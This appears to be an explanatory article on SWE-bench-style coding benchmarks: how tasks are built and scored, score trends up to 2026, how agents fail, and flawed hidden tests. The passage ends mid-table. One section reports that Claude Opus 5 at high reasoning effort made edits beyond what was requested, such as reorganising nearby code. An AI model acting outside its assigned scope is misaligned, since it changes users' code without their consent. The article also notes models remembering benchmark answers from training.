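# What Benchmarks Show About the Limits of Coding Agents on Real Software Repositories

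## Software repositories as a test for AI agents

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that can read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until it decides it has finished. Since 2023 researchers have tested such agents on work from real software projects. A typical task consists of a bug that a user reported, the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and an instruction to fix it. The best-known collection of these tasks is SWE-bench (SWE stands for software engineering). The best model solved about 2% of it in October 2023, and by September 2026 the best score on a cleaned-up version was 97%.

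### Repositories, issues, patches and tests

A repository holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, keep their repositories on GitHub, a website where people outside the project can also report problems and offer fixes. These reports are called issues. An issue is usually a short description of a bug, often with an example that reproduces it, but sometimes it requests a new feature. To resolve an issue, someone writes a patch, which is a set of lines to add and delete, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who control the official code, review the pull request and may merge the patch into the project.

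Most serious projects also keep automated tests, which are small programs that call the main code and check what it returns. A test of a square-root function might call it with 9 and fail unless the answer is 3. Developers rerun the tests after each change to see whether it works and whether it has broken anything else. Careful contributors add a test with each bug fix. This practice made SWE-bench possible, because a test written to check a person's fix can also check an AI agent's.

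Earlier coding assistants only completed code. They took the text of a program up to some point and returned one likely continuation, without running anything. An agent starts from a goal. It might search the repository for a function that the issue mentions, write a short script that reproduces the bug, edit the function, then run the script again and find that the edit made things worse. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a set-up in which the model takes one action per turn and sees the output before choosing the next. The model has a command line, file-editing tools and a budget of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A harness, or scaffold, is the program that runs this loop and gives the model its tools, instructions and limits.

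### Turning old fixes into tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from past changes to real software projects. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the astronomy library astropy. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (identified by a phrase such as "fixes #24") and that changed the project's test files.

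The next stage required running the code. For each candidate, Jimenez and colleagues restored the repository to its state just before the pull request and split the pull request in two. Edits to test files became the test patch. Everything else became the reference patch, the known human solution. They added the tests alone and ran them, then added the reference patch and ran them again. Comparing the two runs yields two sets of tests:

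- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place. They check whether a patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both times. They check that a patch leaves existing behaviour intact.

Each candidate needed at least one fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues also removed candidates that would not install or run, and those whose tests crashed on a missing name before the fix. Such a crash suggests that the test calls a function the human author created for the fix, whose name nobody could guess from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests, and 850 of the tasks came from Django.

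The model receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests or the reference patch. In the median task, the issue is 140 words long, the repository has just under 1,900 files and about 400,000 lines, and the reference patch changes about 15 lines, usually in a single function. The outcome of that task depends on one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A few tasks are far larger, and the biggest reference patch edits 5,888 lines.

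### Scoring, and one task from issue to verdict

To grade a submission, the grader restores the old code, adds the test patch, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. Write F for a task's fail-to-pass tests and P for its pass-to-pass tests. The task's result r is 1 if the patch applies and every test in both F and P passes, and 0 otherwise. Over N tasks:

**resolve rate = 100% × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N**

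Patches receive no partial credit. A patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores zero, just like one that cannot be applied at all. The number of tasks scored also varies slightly. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its machines, and notes that the published score for OpenAI's GPT-5 is based on 477 tasks. Epoch AI expects its own exclusions to have a negligible effect on scores.

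One example, which Jimenez and colleagues print in full, comes from astropy, which can read tables in a text format called QDP. A user reported that astropy recognised commands in these files only in capitals, as in "READ SERR 1 2", although the QDP program ignores case and many people type such files by hand. The issue included a two-line file beginning "read serr 1 2" and the steps to reproduce the error that stopped astropy from reading it.

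Claude 2, then Anthropic's leading model, was given this text and the source file that needed changing. Astropy recognises commands by comparing each line with a pattern, and Claude 2 changed the capitals in that pattern to lowercase. The user's lowercase command now matched, but commands in capitals no longer did, so files that had always worked would now fail. The human developer had instead made the comparison ignore case, and had done the same where the code checks for the word "NO", which marks a missing value.

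The task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test, which was enough by itself to make r = 0. The patch also failed pass-to-pass tests, which shows that it broke parts of the library that had worked before.

A patch can succeed without resembling the human one. In a matplotlib task, a user complained that two plotting options accepted True and False but rejected 1 and 0, which Python programmers often use in their place. Claude 2 added explicit checks for 1 and 0. The human patch treated any value that was not text as true or false, and also removed an old warning. Claude 2's narrower patch passed the tests, so the task counted as resolved. Jimenez and colleagues judged the human version cleaner, but the scoring formula does not measure cleanliness.

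### Why tests of single functions gave way

The standard measure before SWE-bench was HumanEval, a 2021 set of problems in which a model reads a function's description and writes its body. These problems are self-contained and usually take only a few lines of code to solve. Jimenez and colleagues objected that models had little room left to improve on many of the benchmarks of the time, and that the exercises left out most of what makes software work difficult. Someone fixing a bug in a real project has to find the few lines that matter among hundreds of thousands, and other code may depend on what they change.

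The median SWE-bench fix also sits inside one function, so the benchmark might be just the earlier test with a search problem added. The first experiments partly answer this objection. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks (45 of 2,294), while ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. Neither worked as an agent. Each model received the issue and a set of files picked by a keyword search, then wrote a single patch without being able to run it. In almost half the tasks, the search returned none of the files that needed editing, even with room for 27,000 tokens of code.

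Jimenez and colleagues also gave Claude 2 only the files that the reference patch edits, and its success rate rose to 4.8%. When they cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, the rate reached 5.9%. Finding the right code was clearly part of the difficulty, but Claude 2 still failed about 94% of the time when it was shown almost exactly where to make the changes.

Few of these failures were near misses. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's patches by outcome and found that 110 succeeded, 61 passed at least one fail-to-pass test but still failed the task, and 907 passed none of those tests. Giving partial credit would therefore have raised the model's score only slightly.

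These results went out of date quickly once researchers let models run code and try again. SWE-agent, an early agent harness, scored 12.47% in March 2024, according to the SWE-bench website. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that by that August the best agents had reached 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained.

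### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI was interested in the benchmark because it wanted to track how well models could act on their own, which it treats as a possible source of serious risk. A test that understates ability is dangerous for that purpose, and OpenAI's staff had found tasks that looked nearly impossible. In one, a user asks why the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a certain setting. To pass the fail-to-pass test, the library must issue a warning in the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the model never sees.

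OpenAI therefore hired 93 software developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the full set. Three developers reviewed each task separately. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue text was and to what extent the fail-to-pass tests might reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix. OpenAI dropped any task that received a 2 or a 3 from even one developer.

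The screening flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and with other problems included it removed 68.3%. OpenAI admits that the rule probably discarded some sound tasks. From the tasks that passed, OpenAI kept as many of the longer ones as it could and filled the remaining places at random, up to 500. One task that passed comes from sympy, an algebra library. A user reported that a function crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1), and the test checks only that the function now returns the right expression for that input.

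OpenAI published the 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, in collaboration with the benchmark's creators. Its model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the full benchmark. The success rate also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest levels, which had enough tasks for a meaningful comparison. If the overall score had risen only because the new set contained more easy tasks, the rate within each level should have stayed the same. The increase within levels supports OpenAI's explanation that it had mostly removed unfair tasks.

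Still, SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of software work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half come from Django. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that 39% would take under 15 minutes, another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three tasks more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers attempt four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to settle the question, but the ratings are consistent with the size of the fixes. The average reference patch changes 5 lines in the quickest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the group rated at one to four hours.

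### From 33% to 97%

SWE-bench Verified soon became the benchmark that AI companies quoted when they released a model. The table below gives the main steps in its scores. The scores for November 2025 and April 2026 are the model maker's own, taken from the *SWE-bench Verified* page of the directory site There's AI For That. The mid-2025 score of 74.9% comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the last score comes from *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI.

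| Date | System | Resolve rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with the harness Agentless | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| By June 2025 | Claude 3.7 with a custom harness | 70.2% | Brand and Denain |
| About August 2025 | Best published score | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | There's An AI For That |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | There's An AI For That |
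| 1 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Vals AI |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because they use different harnesses and a better harness raises the same model's score. Vals AI avoids this problem by running nearly every model in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. In that harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.4% and Opus 4.7 scores 82.0%, each several points below the score its maker reported. Opus 5's 97.0% also comes from this harness. Better harnesses therefore do not explain the rise in the table's scores, at least over its last year.

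Most of the recent gain came from the longer tasks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, success on fixes of under 15 minutes rose from 88% to 98%, close to the maximum. Success on the 42 tasks that the developers had estimated at one to four hours rose from 40% to 90%. Opus 5 also solved all three tasks above four hours, though three are too few to support a conclusion.

Scores at this level barely distinguish one model from another. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so Opus 5's score of 97% means it failed 15 tasks. Seven models from five companies score 95% or more, and the first solved only ten more tasks than the seventh. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in second place, costs about $0.10 per task to run, compared with $1.29 for Opus 5. Vals AI has declared the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

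OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was still 80.9%. It had found that many of the tests that models kept failing reject correct patches, and that models had seen some of the fixes during training. Those problems, more than saturation, were why it recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still has a section on SWE-bench Verified.

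In June 2025, when the top scores were near 70%, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories on their own. The benchmark is now saturated. Eight months after Brand and Denain, OpenAI argued that further gains increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. Both views could be partly right, since an agent may be good at fixing bugs and also have been trained on some of the answers, but they lead to very different expectations for a project that no model has been trained on. It is therefore unclear how much of a score like 97% is evidence about the agent and how much comes from the test, with its twelve famous projects, small and clearly described bugs, hidden tests and public answers.

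## How an agent works on an issue, and where it fails

A resolve rate measures only how often an agent's final patch passes its tests. The agent may take dozens of steps to produce that patch. The log of those steps, called a trajectory, can show whether the agent misread the request, edited the wrong code or ran out of time.

### The loop

The harness that Vals AI used, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python, according to *Nano SWE Agent*, the project's own description. The model receives a standard prompt and the issue text. It replies with some reasoning and one command for bash, a common command line. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses its next command. Each command runs independently, so changing folders in one step doesn't affect the next.

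According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), if the model's reply has the wrong format or a command takes too long, the harness adds an error message to the conversation and continues. The run ends when the agent prints a fixed completion phrase or reaches a limit on cost or steps. The SWE-bench team runs every model with this same configuration, without tuning it for higher scores, to compare the models rather than the software around them.

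AI companies build more elaborate harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for their customers. OpenCode is a similar open-source product. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes how Claude Code and OpenCode differ from a minimal harness such as mini-SWE-agent. Both have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and send a long set of standing instructions with every step. They also shorten the conversation automatically when it grows too long. A mini-SWE-agent run instead stops once the conversation exceeds the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

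### One run, from request to patch

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to locate the stage at which agents fail, includes a short task that helps illustrate the steps an agent takes. The task comes from OpenRefine, a Java program for cleaning up data. A user complained that importing TSV files, in which tabs separate the columns, removed spaces from the start and end of cells even with trimming switched off.

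The agent first reads this complaint. This step usually produces only a few sentences of reasoning about what has to change. One requirement is missing from the issue. The same importer also handles CSV files, which use commas, and it must keep handling them as it does now. An agent that understands the task as "stop removing spaces on import" has already gone wrong, even if every later step goes smoothly.

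Next the agent searches for the relevant code using words from the issue. Here the search should end at the part of the function parseOneFile that handles TSV. This step was a serious obstacle in the first SWE-bench experiments because the models had to rely on a single keyword search. Agents that can search repeatedly seldom miss the right files altogether. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four models from 2025 and found that the agent failed to touch any file in the human patch in only 3% of cases.

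To reproduce the fault, the agent writes a script based on the issue description. The script might create a small TSV file with spaces around a word, import it with trimming off, and show that the spaces still disappear. This step can fail because the project will not build or the command times out. A less visible problem is that the script covers only the case the agent had in mind, so a script that imports one TSV file cannot reveal that CSV imports have changed.

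The human developer added only two lines to the TSV code, which make the file-reading library keep leading and trailing spaces. An agent that applied the same settings to every kind of file would satisfy the user who complained but break CSV imports for everyone else. Claude 2 made a similar mistake in the astropy task.

The agent can then rerun its script and the project's existing tests, and use any failures to correct the patch. A CSV test could catch the overly broad edit if the agent runs it. Tasks in SWE-RPG have about 2,250 test cases on average, so an agent short of time may run only a few and miss the one that would reveal the mistake.

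Finally, the agent submits its patch. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, uses a set-up copied from mini-SWE-agent, in which the model submits by printing a completion phrase followed by the patch. Some runs reach a limit on time, steps or text before submitting. Liu and Han score those runs like any others, and most of them fail.

### Most failures start before the code

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how often each stage goes wrong. They used 163 tasks, 113 bug fixes and 50 new features, from 31 Python and Java projects. They left the users' requests unedited and prepared two answer keys for each task. One lists the requirements missing from the request, 4.5 per task on average. The other gives a plan that leads to a working patch. GPT-5.4 drafted the keys from material that included the merged pull request, and two of the researchers reviewed each key.

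The researchers ran six models in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, twice on every task. The average resolve rate was 31.5%, and the best pairing, OpenCode with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 49.7%. For each failed run, a separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the agent's steps with the answer keys and picked the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong.

Misunderstood requirements were the largest group of failures for most pairings. They ended 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the pairing. Faulty planning ended 5.5% to 17.8%, and faulty code 7.4% to 37.4%. Together, misunderstood requirements and faulty planning ended 46.7% of runs, about two-thirds of the failures.

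GPT-5.6 Sol, which made these judgements, agreed with human reviewers on 46 of 50 failed runs. A sample of that size is consistent with a true agreement rate of about 81% to 97%. Errors at that rate would probably not change the general ordering, but two features of the method also bias the results towards it. Because only the earliest stage counts, a run that missed a requirement and also contained bad code is counted as a requirements failure. The answer keys also rely on hindsight. Some of the "missing" requirements may be choices that the developers made while writing the fix, which a competent newcomer would have had to ask about, and these agents had nobody to ask.

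The judge's results also depend on what an agent writes down. In OpenCode's trajectories, the judge found 43.8% of the expected points about where to edit, compared with 79.7% in Claude Code's. Yet OpenCode resolved slightly more tasks on average (33.0% against 32.8%). It seems unlikely that OpenCode's agents did as well while identifying so many fewer of these points, so part of the difference is probably in how much of its planning the harness gets the model to write down.

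The same doubt applies to the study's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures in two harnesses. The model resolved about 40% of tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but the judge attributed 26.4% of its Codex runs and 40.5% of its Claude Code runs to requirements failures. It attributed 23.9% and 7.4%, respectively, to faulty code. The harness may change how the model fails, or the judge may label similar failures differently because the two harnesses produce different styles of log.

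### When the request does state everything

Agents also miss explicitly stated requirements. Shi (2026) gives an example in *DeepSWE*, a talk about a benchmark of 113 newly written tasks. When his colleagues at the data company Datacurve read through agent runs, they found that Claude models would explore a repository exhaustively and then implement only part of a request that listed several parallel behaviours.

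Shi's example concerns hooks, which are functions that a program calls at a set moment so that users can add their own behaviour. The request is to support both synchronous hooks, which finish at once, and asynchronous hooks, which take time and have to be waited for. Claude may build only the synchronous version. The write-up of the talk sketches two tests, one with a hook that immediately adds a word to a list and one with a hook that pauses for ten milliseconds first. Code that calls the hook without waiting for it passes the first test but fails the second, because it returns before the word is added. With no partial credit, the agent then scores zero even though the synchronous half works.

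Shi says such omissions occurred in roughly two in three of the Claude runs his team examined. This is probably a share of only the runs tagged as missing a requirement, since Claude Opus 4.8, for example, passes 59% of DeepSWE's tasks. OpenAI's GPT models were the least likely to leave something out, and GPT-5.5 did so less often than GPT-5.4. Shi links this to their literal reading of the prompt, which also makes them more likely to keep a project's existing conventions.

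An agent that tests both behaviours may notice the gap before submitting. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote their own tests in most runs, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much less often. The DeepSWE prompt does not mention writing tests. SWE-bench Pro's prompt includes a line saying, in effect, that the tests are taken care of and the agent need not write any. In the runs that Datacurve examined, this line discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 from checking their work. The line was presumably meant to stop agents from spending effort on tests that the grader would ignore, but writing tests also helps agents find mistakes.

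### What a different harness changes

Gloaguen and colleagues note that companies now train models on the tools their harnesses provide, so a model will probably do best in its own company's harness. If that training makes a large difference, a leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent understates their ability, perhaps by different amounts.

Datacurve, which uses mini-SWE-agent for DeepSWE, compared it with the companies' own harnesses in a pilot on ten SWE-bench Pro tasks and found comparable performance. But a pilot this small would almost certainly fail to detect a real advantage of ten or even twenty percentage points. If each harness attempts each task once, the standard exact test for paired results reaches the usual 5% threshold only when one harness solves at least six tasks that the other fails and fails none that the other solves, which is a gap of at least 60 points.

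In the larger experiment, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance. Their hardest set contains the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with estimated fix times of over an hour. The table shows how many each of five models solved, with repeat runs separated by commas.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
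|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

No harness did best in every comparison. In the median comparison, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Liu and Han calculate that even with 45 tasks, they would detect a true difference of a dozen percentage points only about half the time. They could compare harnesses more precisely on 391 easier tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% of these in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, so Anthropic's harness may help its model a little.

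*SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software for running AI models, reports the opposite result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% in Codex. The benchmark has 53 tasks, so the larger gap is a difference of three tasks.

Older results show a larger gap between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, so a gap of nearly ten points is unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models may depend less on their harness. mini-SWE-agent's developers argue this, saying that the special tools they built for agents in 2024 became largely unnecessary as models improved. The two runs may also have differed in other settings. The evidence does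 not settle which explanation is right, though the newer experiments are better designed because they repeat their runs.

Harnesses still matter a great deal in some cases. On the easier tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two by eight or nine points with the small model Qwen3.8-27B. The model's replies were often cut off at the maximum length, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two ways of managing a model's context window when it was limited to 20,480 tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Shortening old tool output and intervening when the agent repeated itself or stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

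The harness most clearly affects token use and cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that harnesses running the same model differed by up to 40 times in tokens used per solved task, while their success rates differed by no more than eight points. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands tended to fail at checking its work or use up its allowed turns. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models and three to four times as much for another.

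### Instruction files

Developers can also try to help an agent by adding a file to the repository, called AGENTS.md or something similar, which the agent receives along with the task. Over 60,000 public projects include one. It typically contains an overview of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the project's conventions. AI companies recommend these files, and several harnesses have a command that tells the model to write one.

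Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the files help. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no such files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written them. Four models attempted the tasks with no file and with a file written by a model. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' file.

Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. Model-written files increased cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

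The agents responded to the instruction files they were given. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But the overviews did not help them reach the relevant code any sooner, perhaps because finding it was seldom the problem. GPT-5.1 Mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the harness had already supplied its contents.

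These results may understate the value of the developers' files. For the new tasks, a model had rewritten each request as a detailed specification, which left less for an instruction file to add. Success was also measured by tests, which rarely check whether code follows a project's conventions. Zhou and colleagues found that conventions were among the things agents overlooked most often. Codex's trajectories covered only 42% of the expected points about code structure and naming. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend reserving the files for unusual requirements of this kind and leaving out the overview.

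### More thinking, lower score

Most current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text they generate while working through a problem. Higher effort costs more and usually improves results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high and 44% at the next level up on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks with an emphasis on science and engineering. The maximum setting did not raise the score further.

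On FrontierCode 1.1, however, the same model did best at medium effort, with 53.4%, and its score fell at settings above high. FrontierCode, made by the company Cognition, grades whether a patch is good enough to merge and deducts points for changes outside the task. Anthropic found that at higher effort Opus 5 made more edits than requested, such as reorganising nearby code. A brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered the lost performance on most of the affected tasks. Anthropic concludes that the drop is not mainly due to a limitation of the model, although it gives no overall score with the instruction added.

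The effect of raising the effort level varies between models. The newsletter Critical Insights reports that on the hardest FrontierCode tasks, Claude Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 31% at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6% throughout and Opus 4.8 dipped slightly at the top setting. The main leaderboard doesn't show these differences because, according to *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the level with the best result. Someone who leaves the setting on maximum, as Anthropic does in most of its own evaluations, could get worse code than the published score suggests.

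### Which failures a better prompt removes

Unrequested edits are the failure that prompting can most clearly fix, since one instruction removed most of the loss. Prompting can also easily influence whether agents skip tests, but it is less clear that more testing leads to more correct patches. The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues studied tested more when they had instruction files but solved no more tasks. If an agent has misunderstood the request, its own tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

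Agents may resolve far more tasks when the instructions state the details that the tests check. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Many of the repairs added a short detail that the tests required but the instructions had left out, such as an exact value or the order of some items. Kimi K3 resolves 97.5% of the resulting tasks, compared with an average of 46.6% on SWE-RPG. Claude Sonnet 5 resolves 93.2%, compared with an average below 30% on SWE-RPG.

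Clearer instructions cannot explain the whole difference. The two benchmarks use different projects, and Dan and colleagues also discarded tasks with bad tests. SWE-RPG's tasks are recent and absent from earlier benchmarks, so models are less likely to have been trained on the answers. Still, the comparison supports Zhou and colleagues' finding that writing the code is often not the hardest part. It also shows that better prompting is a limited remedy, because the engineers who repaired the instructions could see which details the tests required. A user reporting a bug usually does not have that information, and working out what is required is much of a programmer's job.

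Dropping half of a clearly stated request is probably a harder fault to fix, because the prompt already contains the whole request. Datacurve saw this fault in Claude models up to about mid-2026, but how common it still is remains uncertain. Claude Opus 5 still fails about 31% of DeepSWE's tasks, which combine short requests with long changes, but Anthropic does not break those failures down by cause.

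Some failures also persist when the harness changes. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model in Liu and Han's experiment, failed seven to nine of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks with every harness. Opus 5 failed nine or ten in Claude Code, although it had failed only about four of the same tasks in Vals AI's run. Part of this gap may be because Liu and Han cut their agents off from the internet, where the original fixes are public. Some of the remaining failures may also be due to unfair tests, which OpenAI found in this benchmark.

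## How hidden tests misjudge patches

Most developers write the test for a bug fix after writing the fix, to confirm that it works and to catch any later change that undoes it. The test may call a helper function that the developer has just created, or compare an error message word for word. That causes no trouble inside the project, where everyone works with the same code. But a benchmark uses the same test to judge patches from agents that have never seen the fix.

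Benchmark builders usually run a task's tests only on the old code and the reference patch. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this proves a pass is possible, but not that every correct patch will pass or that every wrong one will fail. The tests may reject a correct patch, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive.

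Zhang and colleagues examined SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents, and looked for requirements that the tests enforced but the issue never stated. A small model failed all eight attempts at one task, from the Python library moto, but passed seven out of eight after one sentence was added to the issue. Across all the tasks repaired this way, passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while unchanged tasks showed no rise when measured again.

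### Four faults

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) sorts the faults in benchmark tasks into four groups: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. Low-coverage tests produce false positives, while the other three mostly produce false negatives.

An overly strict test accepts only one way of writing the fix. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer put part of the fix in a new function named get_annotation, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. If an agent's fix produces correct diagrams but gives the function a different name, it fails because the test file crashes as it loads. The task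 passed both SWE-bench's original filter and the human screening for SWE-bench Verified.

Other strict tests reject patches over smaller details. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) describe a Django task in which the login form had stopped sending browsers the maximum length of a username. The test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255. Some agents stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. Aggarwal and Hu changed the test to check the page instead, and 22 of the 23 failed patches they regraded then passed.

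A prompt is underspecified when the tests cover behaviour that it leaves out. The function nthroot_mod in the algebra library sympy looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function missed it. The developer's pull request fixed this problem and two others, and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The benchmark's prompt contains only that user's report, but its tests cover all three problems. OpenAI saw models fix the reported problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

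*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks from that benchmark, found that the most common problem was low-coverage tests, which check too little. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither tries the new feature. Dan and colleagues found that the tests for a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, cover only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

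Some cases are more arguable, because the patch has a real bug that a reviewer might well forgive. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Django task about passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Patches from 25 agent submissions skipped that step and still passed, because the test uses only the password "secret". They would fail for someone who had entered a password as a number in the settings.

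Some prompts are misleading because they contradict the hidden tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports a case from the book catalogue OpenLibrary in which the prompt specifies one space and the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. In another flipt task, described in the LessWrong post, the prompt is right and the test is wrong. The project's developers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and their test required that behavior. Under the test, "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159, 4" must be false, although it is true. The developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark had already copied the old test.

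Correct patches can also fail because of the software that runs the tests. In one flipt task, any proper solution had to update an example settings file that the hidden test patch also changed. The old grading program could not apply the test patch on top of the agent's edit, so it recorded a failure. Dan and colleagues traced 44 failed runs by two models to such clashes. The clashes stopped after they changed the program to restore such files before applying the test patch.

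### How many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed

In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests of unrequested behaviour, and 5.1% had other problems.

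That makes about 82 flawed tasks. If nobody could pass any of them without knowing the hidden details, the highest possible score would be

**(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%**

OpenAI considered 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible, which suggested that there was little room to improve on the best published score at the time, 80.9%. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97%, or 485 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must also have passed at least 67 of those 82.

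A model could still pass some flawed tasks, because their tests reject many correct patches but not necessarily all of them. It might choose the name the tests expect by luck, or work it out from similar functions nearby. It might also remember the real fix from training. OpenAI found signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had thought almost impossible. So 83.6% is the maximum score only for an agent that never guesses a hidden detail and has never seen the answers. Any points above that are weak evidence of better programming, since at least some of them depend on details missing from the prompt.

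Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gives 10%.

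Part of the disagreement comes from how many tasks each group counted, and part from how often its reviewers found a flaw:

| Tasks counted | Share judged flawed | Flawed tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
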